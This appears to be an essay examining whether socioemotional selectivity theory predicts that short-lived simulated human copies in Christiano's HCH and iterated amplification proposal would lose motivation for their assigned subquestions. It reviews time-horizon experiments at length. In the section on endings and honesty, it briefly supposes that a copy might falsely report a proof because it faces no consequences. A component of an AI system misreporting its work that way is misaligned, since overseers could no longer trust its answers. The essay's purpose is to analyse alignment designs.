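# Socioemotional selectivity theory and the motivation of short-lived human copies

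## The theory and the short-lived copy

Socioemotional selectivity theory, proposed by the Stanford psychologist Laura Carstensen in the early 1990s, is about how people's goals change over adult life. According to the theory, people who see a long future ahead prioritize learning, exploring and meeting new people, while people who see little time left prioritize closeness and emotional meaning. Researchers have mostly used it to study ageing, but its central claim is about how much time people think they have left, so it should apply to anyone who expects an ending soon.

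Some researchers in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend) have proposed a way to train advanced AI that divides hard questions among many copies of one person. Each copy would work on a small piece for minutes or hours and then stop existing. If a short future turns people away from abstract work and towards what they find meaningful, a copy that understood its situation might not concentrate on its piece. Nobody has run such a copy, so the evidence has to come from people whose time is short for other reasons.

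### The paradox of ageing

The theory began as an explanation for what psychologists call the paradox of ageing. Jiang and Carstensen (2023) recount in *COVID-19 reduced age differences in social motivation* that older people have better mental health and report higher emotional well-being than younger people, despite the many hardships of ageing. *Age-Related Enhancements in Positive Emotionality across The Life Span* cites official British figures that show this pattern. Personal well-being is highest after 65, and although it falls from 75 onward, people over 90 still report more happiness and life satisfaction than the middle-aged do.

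Older people also have smaller social networks. According to the research that *Morale in Old Age* summarises, they have fewer peripheral contacts than younger adults but about as many close ones. This suggests a more deliberate process than physical and mental decline, which researchers long gave as the explanation. Liao and Carstensen (2018) also point out in *Future Time Perspective* that networks narrow gradually and change most steeply in the thirties and forties, long before the losses of old age could account for it.

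That last finding is good evidence against decline but weaker evidence for the theory. People in their thirties often have small children and demanding jobs, which would leave them with fewer acquaintances even if they never thought about mortality. Liao and Carstensen also cite work in which people begin to report limits on their future at around 50, so much of the narrowing seems to happen before the feeling that is supposed to cause it.

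*Age patterns in subjective well-being* found that social relationships, lower depression and cognitive states statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the rise in well-being with age. Older people were more satisfied with their relationships and felt less strain from family and friends, as the theory predicts, though some other results did not fit it. The data came from a single point in time, so they can't show what causes what.

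### How a shorter future changes priorities

In the slides *Shifting Temporal Horizons Influence Motivation Across Adulthood*, Carstensen begins explaining the theory with the claim that people can keep track of time, including the time left in their lives, both consciously and subconsciously. People also always set goals within some stretch of time. For example, whether it makes sense to start learning Portuguese depends on how many years someone will have to speak it.

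Age matters in this theory because older people have less time left on average, and most of them know it. As that time shrinks, goals whose benefits come later lose much more value than goals whose benefits come during the pursuit itself. The second kind therefore becomes relatively more important, even if people want it no more intensely than before. Reed and Carstensen (2012) state in *The Theory Behind the Age-Related Positivity Effect* that the same core set of goals operates throughout adulthood and that only their relative importance changes. An 85-year-old may still enjoy learning but choose it less often over an evening with old friends.

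Reed and Carstensen also argue on evolutionary grounds that striving for oneself early in life and attending to emotional goals later, when doing so tends to help one's kin, would improve reproductive success. They note that grandchildren survive more often when grandparents are around. This might explain how the shift evolved, but the claim about time and goals doesn't depend on it.

Socioemotional selectivity theory attributes differences in motivation between young and old people to how much time they think they have left, which usually shrinks with age. These differences should therefore change with people's expectations, whereas biological decline would make them fairly fixed. A young person who sees an ending coming should choose like an old person, and an old person who comes to expect many more years should choose like a young one. *Socioemotional Selectivity Theory* (Carstensen,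 2021) extends the claim to endings unrelated to age, such as moving to another place or falling severely ill. Liao and Carstensen observe that some 70-year-olds feel that their time is limited, while others feel that they have plenty. *The Influence of a Sense of Time on Human Development* (Carstensen, 2006) holds that time left gradually becomes a better predictor than age for a range of cognitive, emotional and motivational measures.

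According to socioemotional selectivity theory, people's priorities shift when they perceive that their time is short. The theory predicts this shift in someone who wrongly believes he will die next month, but not in someone who is dying without knowing it. A copy's short lifespan would therefore affect its priorities only if the copy knew or suspected how short it was.

The theory's scope is less clear. *Taking time seriously* (Carstensen, Isaacowitz and Charles, 1999), its best-known statement, concerns social goals and sorts social motives into those about knowledge and those about emotion. The paper also argues that the sense of time is integral to human motivation generally, and later research has applied the idea to attention, memory and decision-making. But proving a theorem alone is not a social goal in the ordinary sense, and a finding about whom people want to see doesn't automatically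 apply to it.

The theory has weaknesses even when applied to ordinary human lives. Chu and Carstensen (2022), in *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory*, acknowledge several studies in which people who saw their future as more limited did not have better emotional well-being, and some in which they had worse. The review *The influence of age on emotion-regulatory strategies, emotional work demands* found only partial and indirect support for the theory in workplaces, largely because the studies inferred changes in time horizon from workers' ages without testing for them. The well-being findings don't rule out applying the theory to short-lived copies, because that requires only the narrower claim that a short horizon reorders goals, which could be true even if it made nobody happier.

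### The two classes of goals

Knowledge-related goals, such as learning a skill, exploring an unfamiliar city or getting to know a stranger who may be useful or interesting, bring most of their benefits later. Emotion-related goals bring their benefits in the present. Examples include spending time with a sister, savouring a meal and doing something that feels meaningful. Liao and Carstensen describe them as goals "realized in the doing". The examples in *An Open Time Perspective and Social Support to Sustain in Healthcare Work* suggest that an employee with an open future would seek new information and new contacts, while one with a limited future would rather deepen existing relationships. The most recent restatement by Carstensen's group, *What's time got to do with it?* (2024), distinguishes emotionally meaningful experience in the present from goals that "hold future utility".

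The emotional class is broad. Fung and Fung (2024), in *Emotionally Meaningful Goals in Late Adulthood*, reviewed studies going back to 1992 and found that researchers had measured these goals in various ways, most commonly as a preference for positive over negative things, but also as a preference for emotionally close people. Carstensen's earliest formulation had a third class, goals about one's own self-concept. Liao and Carstensen explain that this class was later dropped because researchers couldn't distinguish such goals from emotionally meaningful ones in practice.

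These versions predict different behavior from a copy facing tedious mathematics. A copy that wanted pleasant feelings would have a reason to stop. One that wanted its remaining time to mean something might carry on if it thought the work mattered. One that wanted closeness would presumably like to call home, which the arrangement may not allow.

The two classes are also classes of goals, not activities. A person might read a French novel to improve her French or for pleasure. A copy could work on its problem out of curiosity, out of enjoyment, or because someone is relying on it. The last motive fits neither class well, because the benefit comes later, as with learning, but goes to whoever asked the question rather than to the copy, which will be gone.

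### Iterated amplification and HCH

A small example, adapted from a comment by Vaniver on Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), shows how the proposal gives rise to such copies. Suppose a man called Hugh wants to know whether a mathematical conjecture is true. He can't prove it, but he can see that it would follow from three smaller results, lemmas A, B and C. He has a machine that answers questions exactly as he would, so he asks it about each lemma in a separate subquestion. In effect, three copies of Hugh start work, one on each lemma.

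Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a survey of ways to build large answers out of short pieces of human work, allows each copy 15 minutes. The copy with lemma A finds it too hard, so, like Hugh, it uses the machine to pass on three smaller lemmas, Aa, Ab and Ac. The copy that receives Aa proves it, returns the proof and ends. The copy above combines the three results into a verdict on A and ends in turn. Hugh sees only the answers on A, B and C. If the copies working on B and C divide their lemmas in the same way, twelve copies have worked for him for a total of three hours, none of them for longer than 15 minutes.

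Christiano called this arrangement HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". The acronym is recursive because Hugh consults a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano offered HCH as a precise way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment". Beth Barnes, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), described the aim as modeling what someone would answer with more thought and resources.

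The allowance need not be 15 minutes. Commenters on Christiano's post discussed an hour and a day, and one asked him what a tree could do with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day each. Such a tree contains over a billion people. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. In the cleanest version, a copy's clock stops while it waits for answers, so even a copy near the top of an enormous tree would experience only its own short allowance.

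Iterated amplification is a training method meant to approximate HCH, an ideal that nobody can build. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, designed it for tasks such as setting economic policy, where people can neither demonstrate a good answer nor reliably recognise one. A person takes a question, identifies useful subquestions, has the current AI answer them, and combines the results. The AI then learns to predict what the person and AI together produced. At first the AI's answers are random and the person does everything. Once the AI has learned to give simple answers, the person can use them to produce slightly better ones, which the AI then learns to give. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to denote a human answering with access to a model M. In the most straightforward version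 of the method, the trainers repeatedly train M to imitate Amp(M).

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The AI learned to solve them almost as quickly as when it was trained on correct answers. But a hand-written program stood in for the person, so the experiment provides no evidence about what a human would do in that role or whether they would stay interested.

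The copies' interest in the work matters because the scheme depends on every copy. Ought warns that a wrong answer in the middle of the tree can corrupt the final answer if the people using it aren't careful. Ordinary mistakes might partly cancel out or get caught. A loss of motivation is less likely to, because all the copies have the same temperament. If Hugh tends to stop working when he learns that he has 15 minutes left, the copy checking the work has the same tendency as the copy that did it.

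### Two meanings of "copy"

The discussion so far treats the copies as people, but "copy" can also mean a simulation or a prediction. A *simulated* copy would be a running process with Hugh's memories and habits of thought. It would read the lemma, think about it and make choices, and it could know that it will end once it replies. A *predicted* answer is only an AI system's forecast of what Hugh would write.

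Christiano's post describes two versions of HCH. The ideal version imitates Hugh perfectly. The version one might actually build, HCHᴾ, uses a prediction algorithm P and consists of P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Christiano and colleagues took the second approach, training a "human predictor" on records of the subquestions and final answers that their stand-in for a person produced. A real person would produce those records on an ordinary working day, expecting to go home afterwards. A system that predicts that person's answers need not represent any belief about ending in 15 minutes. The theory attributes changes in motivation to a belief about how much time is left, so it would not apply to a system without that belief. The finished AI resembles a crowd of Hughs even less, because training discards the tree and the AI may learn to solve the whole problem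 quite differently.

The boundary is not entirely sharp. If the predictor's input mentions that the answerer will exist for only 15 minutes, a good predictor should forecast what Hugh would write after being told that, so the forecast will reflect his reaction to the news. Designers could presumably avoid this by leaving the information out.

That is harder with a simulated copy. Richard Kennaway, another commenter, asked of the Hugh at the nth level, "Does Hugh^n know he's Hugh^n?" Vaniver did not answer directly, but suggested passing down a number to show how finely the question had already been divided. A copy that reads this number can work out that it is a copy. Even without the number, a man who understands the scheme and finds a lemma in front of him has good reason to wonder whether he is a copy.

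HCH is defined by the answer Hugh would give if he had the machine, and that Hugh would have the rest of his life ahead of him. A simulation that made less effort because it was about to end might faithfully represent a man in its position, but it would still be a bad implementation of HCH. The worry about motivation therefore applies mainly to versions of HCH built from simulated people who know their situation. It has much less force against the trained predictors that Christiano and colleagues proposed.

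### Free choice and assigned work

The theory mostly describes what people choose when they are free to choose, which affects how relevant it is to those simulated people. The standard experimental question asks participants to imagine half an hour of free time "with no pressing commitment" and to pick one of three people to spend it with. The copy in the example has half that time, and it does have a pressing commitment, since Ought states the intended behaviour of each instance as "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you."

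Reed and Carstensen treat this difference as part of the theory. They study the positivity effect, the tendency of older adults to attend to and remember positive material over negative more than younger adults do. They expect the effect when people can follow their habitual goals without interference, and expect it to disappear when the situation imposes conflicting goals or when attending to one's feelings would carry significant risks. By the same logic, a copy with a definite assignment might show little of the shift that a short future would otherwise produce. This is an extrapolation, since their prediction is about what older people look at and remember during a study and doesn't directly cover effort.

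It also assumes that the copy stays committed to the assignment. A volunteer who follows a psychologist's instructions gives up an hour or so and then gets on with life, whereas the copy would be giving up all the time it has. Liao and Carstensen raise a related possibility, that people whose circumstances prevent them from pursuing their changed goals may suffer for it. A copy might then accept its lemma but feel wretched and do poor work. HCH needs engagement, meaning sustained and careful effort until the answer is done, and a copy's agreement to the task doesn't guarantee that.

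The short-lived copy is a person who believes that only minutes or hours remain, and who has agreed to answer one abstract subquestion from another instance of the same person. Would the change in priorities that Carstensen's theory predicts be strong enough to draw the copy's effort away from the subquestion before it is finished?

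## Experiments in which people imagine having little time left

Psychologists can ask volunteers to imagine that they have little time left to live. This changes how much time people have in mind without changing their age, health or circumstances. It is therefore a better test of whether perceived time affects motivation than a comparison between young and old people, who differ in many other ways. Chu and Carstensen consider these experiments the strongest support for the theory's central claim.

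### Choosing among three people

In the best-known task, which Barbara Fredrickson and Carstensen introduced in 1990, participants choose who to spend a free half hour with: a close relative, the author of a book they have just read, or a new acquaintance with whom they seem to have a lot in common. The researchers had already found that people associate the relative with emotional closeness, the author with information, and the acquaintance with a possible future friendship. Participants' choices therefore reveal something about their goals without the researchers having to ask about them.

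With no further instructions, older people strongly preferred the relative, while younger people divided their choices fairly evenly. When told to imagine an ending, such as a move across the country, younger people also preferred the relative.

Fung, Carstensen and Lutz (1999), in *Influence of time on social preferences*, also asked older people to imagine a telephone call from their doctor about a medical advance that would let them live far longer than they expected. Their preference for familiar company disappeared. A wish to see family before moving away can't explain this result. Neither can the idea that older people prefer their families because they are too tired for strangers, since an imaginary telephone call would not have given them more energy.

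When older people imagined having extra years, their preference for the relative disappeared but did not reverse. They chose much as young people ordinarily do, so the relative still got a fair share of the choices. This fits Reed and Carstensen's claim that only the relative importance of goals changes. It also means that young people who imagine a move shift from roughly equal interest in the three companions to a preference for one of them, and need not have lost all interest in the author.

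Fung and Carstensen found a similar pattern with advertisements in 2003. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Reminders of Years Left, Not Lived, Motivate Older People*, older adults were more likely than younger ones to prefer a slogan such as "Capture those special moments" to "Capture the unexpected world". The preference disappeared among older people who first imagined living 20 years longer than they had expected. Carstensen's slides show another pair of adverts, one promising that success is within reach and the other urging people to take time for the ones they love.

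In the advertising experiment, nobody was choosing a companion, so the effect of time extends beyond social choices. The result also suggests that having little time left changes which reasons appeal to people. If that holds for a copy of Hugh, a subquestion that mentions who needs the answer might keep the copy's attention better than the same subquestion presented as an interesting puzzle. But this is only a guess, because liking a slogan takes a few seconds and no effort.

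### Hong Kong before and after 1997

The same 1999 paper includes evidence from a real ending. Britain returned Hong Kong to China in July 1997, and Fung and colleagues treated the handover as the end of a political era. One year before the handover, only older people in Hong Kong preferred familiar companions. Two months before it, both younger and older people did. One year after it, the preference was again limited to older people.

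The return to normal is the most persuasive evidence, because the preference should have persisted if younger people had become more attached to their families for some lasting reason, such as a change in the economy. The date of the handover had been public since 1984, so young people who showed no shift a year ahead already knew that it was coming. Knowing about an ending apparently had little effect until the ending was near, and a copy with 15 minutes would always be near its ending.

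The handover was not a controlled experiment, though, because there was no comparison group of Hong Kong residents who did not face it. People may also have wanted familiar company in the spring of 1997 because they were worried about the new government, whether or not they felt that time was running out. The half hour and the three companions were presumably still imaginary, even though the handover was real.

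Chu and Carstensen report that Fung's group has since used the task in several cultures and countries with similar results. Carstensen adds that young people's preferences also come to resemble those of old people after epidemics and terrorism. These replications make it unlikely that the original result was a fluke or peculiar to American students. But all these studies use the same three companions, and replication doesn't remove that weakness.

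### Blocked goals and reminders of death

An imagined move shortens the time people have left and also separates them from the new acquaintance. A young woman who would have liked to make a friend may choose to see her sister instead because the friendship couldn't continue after the move. On this account, people turn to their families whenever something blocks their other goals, and a lack of time is only one possible obstacle.

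Asking people to imagine illness or early death raises a different problem. It may frighten them, and frightened people may want the company of those they love. If so, thinking about death would cause the shift even in people who expect to live to 90, and a harmless ending would not cause it.

Fung and Carstensen considered alternatives to the theory in their 2004 paper, *Motivational Changes in Response to Blocked Goals and Foreshortened Time*. Testing these alternatives requires separating limited time from blocked goals and reminders of death, which the usual instructions combine. For example, researchers could describe an obstacle that involves no ending, such as being unable to afford a planned course of study. If blocked goals produce the shift, people facing that obstacle should turn to their families, but if limited time produces it, they should look for another way to study. Researchers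 could also remind people of death without suggesting that their own is any closer than they thought. Chu and Carstensen state that every experiment on time horizons has supported the theory, and they presumably include the 2004 paper.

The experiments already described also help distinguish the accounts. Young people shifted toward familiar company in both the cross-country move and the Hong Kong handover, neither of which involved death. The doctor's telephone call brings up the length of one's life, and therefore its end, but it made older people less attached to familiar company. So thoughts of death are not necessary for the shift and probably not sufficient.

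Blocked goals are harder to rule out as an explanation. According to the theory, goals with later benefits lose value near an ending, which amounts to saying that a lack of time blocks them and extra years would unblock them. The two explanations lead to different predictions only for obstacles other than endings, so an experiment that varies only time can't distinguish them.

A copy of Hugh is short of time, can't pursue most of what Hugh cares about, and may see its end as death. All three accounts therefore predict some change in its priorities, but they imply different remedies. If the change came from fear of death, it would help to copy someone who is calm about dying. If it came from blocked goals, letting the copy send a message home might help. Neither measure would do much if the change came from the shortness of the time itself.

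### Memory for positive material

Barber and colleagues (2016) tested memory rather than stated preferences, and their paper's title gives the result: *Thinking About a Limited Future Enhances the Positivity of Younger and Older Adults' Recall*. Man and Turliuc (2024) write in *The Effect of Future Time Perspective on Emotions and Personal Goals* that participants imagined they had only six months left to live. Young people then showed the positivity effect, which older adults ordinarily show without that instruction.

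The memory results are useful evidence because people have less control over what they remember than over which companion they pick. A participant who guesses that the experimenter expects her to choose her mother can easily do so. She would find it harder to guess that she is supposed to remember more of the cheerful material, and harder still to do it on purpose.

The experiment has limited bearing on the copy because it used emotional material, and a lemma has no emotional tone. The copy might dwell on approaches that seemed to be working and neglect those that failed, which would be a real handicap in mathematics, but the experiment doesn't show that the effect extends that far. Reed and Carstensen would also expect a conflicting task to suppress the effect.

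### Hope

Davis and Hicks (2013), in *Maintaining Hope at the 11th Hour*, measured hope, which is closer to engagement. They define hope as the belief that one can reach one's goals. Their questionnaire divides it into agency, the determination to pursue goals, and pathways, the ability to think of ways to reach them. For one agency item, people rate how far they agree that they are energetically pursuing their goals at present, and a copy that disagreed would be unlikely to finish proving its lemma.

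Their first experiment was a pilot study of 124 students at Texas A&M University. Some students read that the semester would last another tenth of a year, and others that it would last another 1,200 hours. The description in hours was meant to make the remaining time feel shorter, but 1,200 hours is longer than a tenth of a year, which is about 880 hours. The two groups reported about the same amount of hope.

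In the next experiment, Davis and Hicks gave 156 students a more direct instruction. They told some that, according to recent research, people have less time than they think to accomplish their goals, and told the rest that people have more. Each student then described three personal goals and explained why the time for achieving them was limited or plentiful. The limited-time group felt afterwards that they had less time, but in a simple comparison the groups again did not differ reliably in average hope.

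Davis and Hicks found a clear overall drop in hope only in their final experiment, an online study in which they analysed answers from 219 people. They added a control group whose members described three goals without reading anything about time. On an eight-point scale, hope averaged 5.30 in the limited-time group, 5.85 in the control group and 5.79 among people who had read that time was plentiful. For agency alone, the averages were 5.00 in the limited-time group and 5.71 in the control group. The control and plentiful-time groups barely differed, so the limited-time instruction must have lowered hope, rather than the plentiful-time instruction raising it.

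The abstract describes lower hope under limited time as a finding of all the studies, which overstates the results of the first two experiments. Davis and Hicks found more consistently that the effect depended on authenticity, which roughly means how well people know their own motives and how far they act on their values. In the last two experiments, people low in authenticity lost a good deal of hope when they thought about limited time, while people high in authenticity lost essentially none. The pilot study gave weak evidence of the same pattern.

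That difference matters for HCH because all of Hugh's copies share his temperament. Depending on whom the designers copied, every copy might be vulnerable or almost none might be, so an average drop of half a point would not describe any actual tree very well.

It is less clear that the drop would occur when the goal can be finished in the time available. Participants had to explain why time was short for their own goals, such as careers and families, which comes close to telling them to feel less hopeful about those goals. A copy with 15 minutes can't finish raising Hugh's children, but it may well be able to prove a small lemma. Low hope about everything else in its life could make it less hopeful about the lemma too, or could leave the lemma as the one thing still worth attempting. Davis and Hicks didn't give anyone a task to complete, so their results don't show which would happen.

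### Goals and mood

Man and Turliuc let people name their own goals instead of choosing among three companions. They analysed the answers of 60 young adults aged 20 to 35 and 60 older adults aged 65 to 85 in Romania. Each participant imagined having some free time with a family member, named the most important goal they would like to discuss, talked about it for two minutes and completed a mood questionnaire. After a one-minute break, half the participants imagined that a drug they had tested would shorten their lives by about ten years, and the other half imagined that it would lengthen their lives by about 20. Everyone then named a goal, talked about it and rated their mood again.

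The table gives the percentage of participants who named each kind of goal. "Before" refers to the first round, when participants had not yet heard about the drug.

| Kind of goal | Young: before | Young: shorter life | Young: longer life | Older: before | Older: shorter life | Older: longer life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 70 | 13 | 43 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Own well-being | 2 | 43 | 10 | 53 | 43 | 30 |
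| Supporting others | 15 | 37 | 47 | 28 | 20 | 43 |
| House | 13 | 3 | 0 | 17 | 3 | 17 |
| Arrangements for after death | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 0 |

Among young people who imagined a shorter life, the share who named a knowledge-related goal fell from 70% to 13%, as the theory predicts. But it also fell to 43% among those who imagined a longer life, which the theory doesn't predict. Everybody had just spent two minutes on their most important goal, and some may have moved on to the next one. Man and Turliuc acknowledge that the fixed order could explain part of the pattern. It is safer to compare the two groups of young people in the second round, where four out of 30 named a knowledge-related goal after imagining a shorter life and 13 out of 30 after imagining a longer one. That difference is still substantial, though it comes from few people.

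It is also strange that losing ten years had an effect. A 28-year-old who loses a decade can still expect to live for several more, which is plenty of time to retrain or explore new places. If people considered only how long they could use what they learned, losing a distant decade should hardly matter. The shock of the news probably contributed to the effect, and participants' sense of what the experimenter wanted to hear may have too.

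A third of the older people who imagined a shorter life chose goals about what would happen after their deaths, such as making a clear will, getting property documents in order or telling their families where to bury them. Checking property documents is tedious, and the benefit goes to other people after the person who did it has died. Such work is closer to the copy's situation than anything in the three-companion task, and these people gave it priority when they imagined that their time was short. A limited future evidently doesn't make all dull work with later benefits unattractive. However, these people were looking after their own families, while a copy would be working for whoever wanted to know about the lemma. The instructions had also told participants to picture a conversation with a relative.

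Both young and older people felt more scared, upset and nervous after imagining a shorter life, while their positive feelings stayed about the same. On the questionnaire's scale of 10 to 50, negative feelings rose from 22.7 to 25.8 among the young and from 19.0 to 23.8 among older people. Negative feelings also rose in those who imagined a longer life, from 20.5 to 23.0 among the young and from 19.0 to 20.3 among older people.

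For young people, good news about their lifespan raised negative feelings almost as much as bad news did. Man and Turliuc suggest that a prolonged future may bring pressure and fear of the unknown. Any dramatic story about a drug may also make people uneasy, or people may rate their mood lower the second time they are asked. A group that answered the questions twice without hearing about a drug would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the experiment had none. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that a copy would be distressed because its time was short.

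### Whether every experiment supports the theory

Chu and Carstensen wrote in 2022 that, to their knowledge, every study that experimentally manipulated time horizons had supported the theory's core tenet, while questionnaire studies had mixed results. The experiments described so far don't contradict this claim if the tenet is only that people near an ending come to prefer emotionally close company. Davis and Hicks measured hope, which isn't part of that tenet, and Man and Turliuc published later than Chu and Carstensen.

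One earlier paper shows that the effect is more fragile than the claim suggests. *Time perspective and social preference in older and younger adults* (Segerstrom, Geiger and colleagues, 2016) reports two studies, one with 101 younger adults and another with 42 younger and 39 older adults. Both varied how much time people thought they had and how tired they were from exercising self-control. Limited time made participants favour close companions over knowledgeable ones, as usual, but only when they were not tired. In the second study, tired younger adults preferred close companions however much time they imagined having, while tired older adults divided their choices more equally, again regardless of time.

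The predicted shift occurred in rested people, which could count as support for the theory. But half of the design produced no shift, which a reader of Chu and Carstensen's sentence wouldn't expect. Man and Turliuc also cite a 2020 study by Fung and colleagues in which time perspective changed the goals of older adults only. That result is awkward for the theory because young people's priorities have the most room to change when their time runs short. Chu and Carstensen are right about the usual direction of the effect, but the experiments don't show that it appears in everyone or under all conditions.

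The fatigue result probably isn't reassuring, even though proving lemmas is tiring and tired people didn't respond to limited time. Every copy starts in the state Hugh was in when the designers copied him, and they would presumably choose a moment when he was alert. Limited time did have an effect on alert people. If the copy later became tired, the results for young adults suggest that it would want close company anyway, for reasons unrelated to time.

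### From choosing company to working on a lemma

Nearly all these results depend on what people say they would do. Participants can choose a sister over an author without giving anything up, because neither will appear, and people may be poor judges of how they would behave if they really had little time. The real effect could be larger or smaller than these results suggest. Imagined limits are fairly mild. After the instructions in the final experiment by Davis and Hicks, the limited-time group rated its future at 2.97 on a seven-point scale from limited to open, about one point below the control group. A copy that believed it had 15 minutes left would be at the bottom of that scale, so it might react much more strongly. But people who imagine an ending may give the answer they think a decent person would give, such as wanting to see their families, when they would really carry on with what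 they were doing.

Participants can also guess what the experiment is about. If a researcher asks someone to choose a companion, then announces an ending and asks again, the person will probably assume that the answer should change. Man and Turliuc's procedure may have made this worse. They excluded 18 of 138 participants because they didn't mention, while talking about their goals, that their lives had become shorter or longer. This check was meant to confirm that participants had understood the instructions, but it also removed people who understood them and carried on as before. Those people are of most interest for HCH. The memory experiment by Barber and colleagues is less open to this objection, and so is the evidence from Hong Kong, where the ending was real.

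Even if people answer sincerely and accurately, choosing whom to meet is different from working on a problem. In the three-companion task, participants choose how to spend a free half hour, but they cannot decline company to finish a piece of work. A woman who would rather see her sister than an author might still put both off if a colleague were waiting for her answer.

The knowledge-related choices in these experiments also differ from the copy's work because they benefit the participant, who may not be around to gain from meeting the author or the new acquaintance if an ending is near. The copy's proof would go to the copy above even if its writer had 50 years to live, so a short future doesn't remove the main reason for the work. A more relevant experiment would give people a dull problem to solve for somebody waiting for the answer, tell half of them that an ending was near, and record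 how long they kept working.

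## Experiments on ordinary endings and short tasks

Few people emigrate or receive sudden news about their lifespan, but everyone experiences smaller endings, such as the end of a holiday or the last dessert before a diet. These are closer in scale to the few minutes or hours a copy lives. Researchers can also arrange such endings or study people just before they happen, so some of the evidence relies less on imagination than the experiments with imagined time limits did.

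### Old favourites before a temporary ending

Winet and O'Brien (2023), in *Ending on a familiar note*, studied whether people about to lose access to some pleasure for a while would spend their last chance on something new or on an old favourite. They ran eight experiments with 5,889 people in total and preregistered them all, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. In all seven experiments that offered the choice, an ending moved people towards the familiar option, whereas popular talk of "bucket lists" suggests that people near an ending want new experiences.

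*Essays on Novelty and Familiarity Seeking in Temporal and Social Contexts* (Winet, 2023) describes the experiments in full. In the simplest, people made ten choices, such as whether to go to a restaurant they had visited and loved or one they had never visited but would love to try. Both options required the same money and time. In the ending condition, people also read that this would be their last visit to a restaurant for quite some time. Other experiments used endings that people expected to happen. In one, participants found links to a song they knew well and a song they had never heard. A lottery then assigned some of them to give up music for a week, and everyone chose one of the two songs to hear on the spot.

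The table gives the percentage who chose the familiar option in each experiment, or the average share of familiar choices in the ten-choice experiments.

| Ending | People | With ending | Without ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined last chance, ten activities (online workers) | 501 | 42 | 34 |
| Imagined last chance, ten activities (university volunteers) | 460 | 39 | 31 |
| Imagined last chance, ten activities (MBA students) | 163 | 45 | 25 |
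| New Year's resolution starting in four days | 257 | 68 | 44 a month later, 48 after three months |
| A week without a favourite pastime | 301 | 66 | 55 |
| Few chances to eat out in the coming month | 501 | 67 | 49 |
| Imagined last chance, ten activities (repeat) | 501 | 49 | 35 |
| A week without music | 580 | 60 | 40 |
| Restaurant closures in March 2020, imagined meal | 607 | 76 | 60 |
| Restaurant closures in March 2020, last meal out or next delivery | 607 | 81 | 63 |

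In the five comparisons for which Winet reports odds ratios, an ending multiplied the odds of a familiar choice by 1.6 to 2.5. The weakest of these results, from the week without a favourite pastime, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the ten-choice experiments, people still chose the new option more often than the familiar one when they faced an ending.

The New Year's experiment followed the same people from 28 December onwards and excluded anyone who had no resolution. People may simply feel more sentimental in the week after Christmas, and unlike the randomised experiments, this one had no comparison group that could rule that out. The gift card experiment is more convincing. People wrote about how few or how many chances they would have to eat out in the next month, then entered a raffle for a real $30 restaurant card that would expire after that month.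 Those who had written about few chances more often asked for a card to a restaurant they already knew.

A follow-up study suggests that people who chose the familiar song were right to do so. All 503 participants expected a week without music and chose a last song, but some then had to listen to the song they had not chosen. People who wanted the familiar song rated the experience 10.0 out of 11 when they heard it and 8.4 when they heard the new one. People who wanted the new song enjoyed the two about equally.

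As with the imagined move across the country, fear of dying can't explain the shift towards familiar songs. Blocked goals might explain it, because someone who discovers a new song they love can't play it again until the week is over. Winet acknowledges that worry about leaving a new interest unsatisfied could contribute to the effect.

All eight experiments concern leisure. Participants chose between pleasures or rated one, and none had work to finish for someone else. Winet suggests that a last dessert may feel more personal than a last chance to schedule a work task, and expects endings to have less effect when little seems to be at stake. On that view, a copy's approaching end might not change its motivation to work on its lemma. The copy might also regard its last 15 minutes as its most personal time and want to spend them on something else.

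### The wish for a meaningful ending

A familiar restaurant is a safer choice than a new one because its food is reliably good and because it may already mean something to the person who goes there. Winet and O'Brien tried to separate these two reasons by asking 2,004 people to imagine a walk around town. Construction left only one route open, so participants could not choose where to go. The route was either dull or full of interesting sights and smells, and it either had a connection with their life story or had none. Half the participants were told that this was their last walk of the season, and the rest that they could take many more. Everyone rated the walk from −5 to +5.

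Meaning mattered more when the walk was the last of the season. A personal connection then raised the average rating from −0.06 to 2.65, compared with an increase from 0.99 to 2.08 when many more walks were to come. Interesting surroundings, which added excitement, also made the walk more attractive, but the size of that benefit did not reliably depend on whether the walk was the last.

Most of this change came from the meaningless routes, whose average rating fell by about one point when the walk was the last, while that of meaningful routes rose by a little over half a point. This may be the most relevant result for a copy of Hugh, who doesn't choose his lemma either. If the pattern extended to work, knowing that a task was his last would make him resent a pointless lemma more and value a meaningful one more. But the participants only rated an imaginary walk, and the routes' meaning came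 from a sentimental connection with a place, a kind of meaning few lemmas have.

The other evidence about meaning is more mixed. In the music experiment, people facing a week without songs rated how much they cared about sentimental feelings at an average of 4.22 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.52 in the comparison group. But because of a programming error, those facing the ending always chose a song before giving their reason, so some may have fitted the reason to the choice. In the repeat of the ten-choice experiment, 37% of those facing endings said they put sentimental connection ahead of pure pleasure, compared with 23% of the others, so most people near an ending still put pleasure first. But when 250 people described in their own words what they wanted from a last night in town, 64% classified their own answers as mainly about meaning. A wish for meaning probably contributes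 to the shift, but it may not be the main motive for most people.

Winet uses the same idea to explain two findings about honesty that seem to conflict. Effron, Bryan and Murnighan found in 2015 that people cheated more near an ending, while Touré-Tillery and Fishbach found in 2012 that they cheated less. Winet suggests that one situation may have reminded people of their wish to be competent and the other of their wish to be moral. This explanation could fit either result, so it doesn't predict what a copy would do. A copy that falsely reported a proof would never face the consequences, so it matters whether copies would cheat more or less near their end.

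### When exploring stops paying

A preference for familiar things near an ending may not come from emotion. Someone who cared only about the total payoff would also explore less when few choices remained, because anything they learned could improve fewer later choices. The expected improvement is called the value of information, and it is zero at the last choice.

Suppose a player can use two slot machines. The known machine pays an average of 0.6 points per try. The unknown machine pays either one point or nothing, and the player considers every chance of winning from 0 to 1 equally likely. This uniform prior has a mean of 0.5, so the first try on the unknown machine pays an average of 0.1 points less than a try on the known one.

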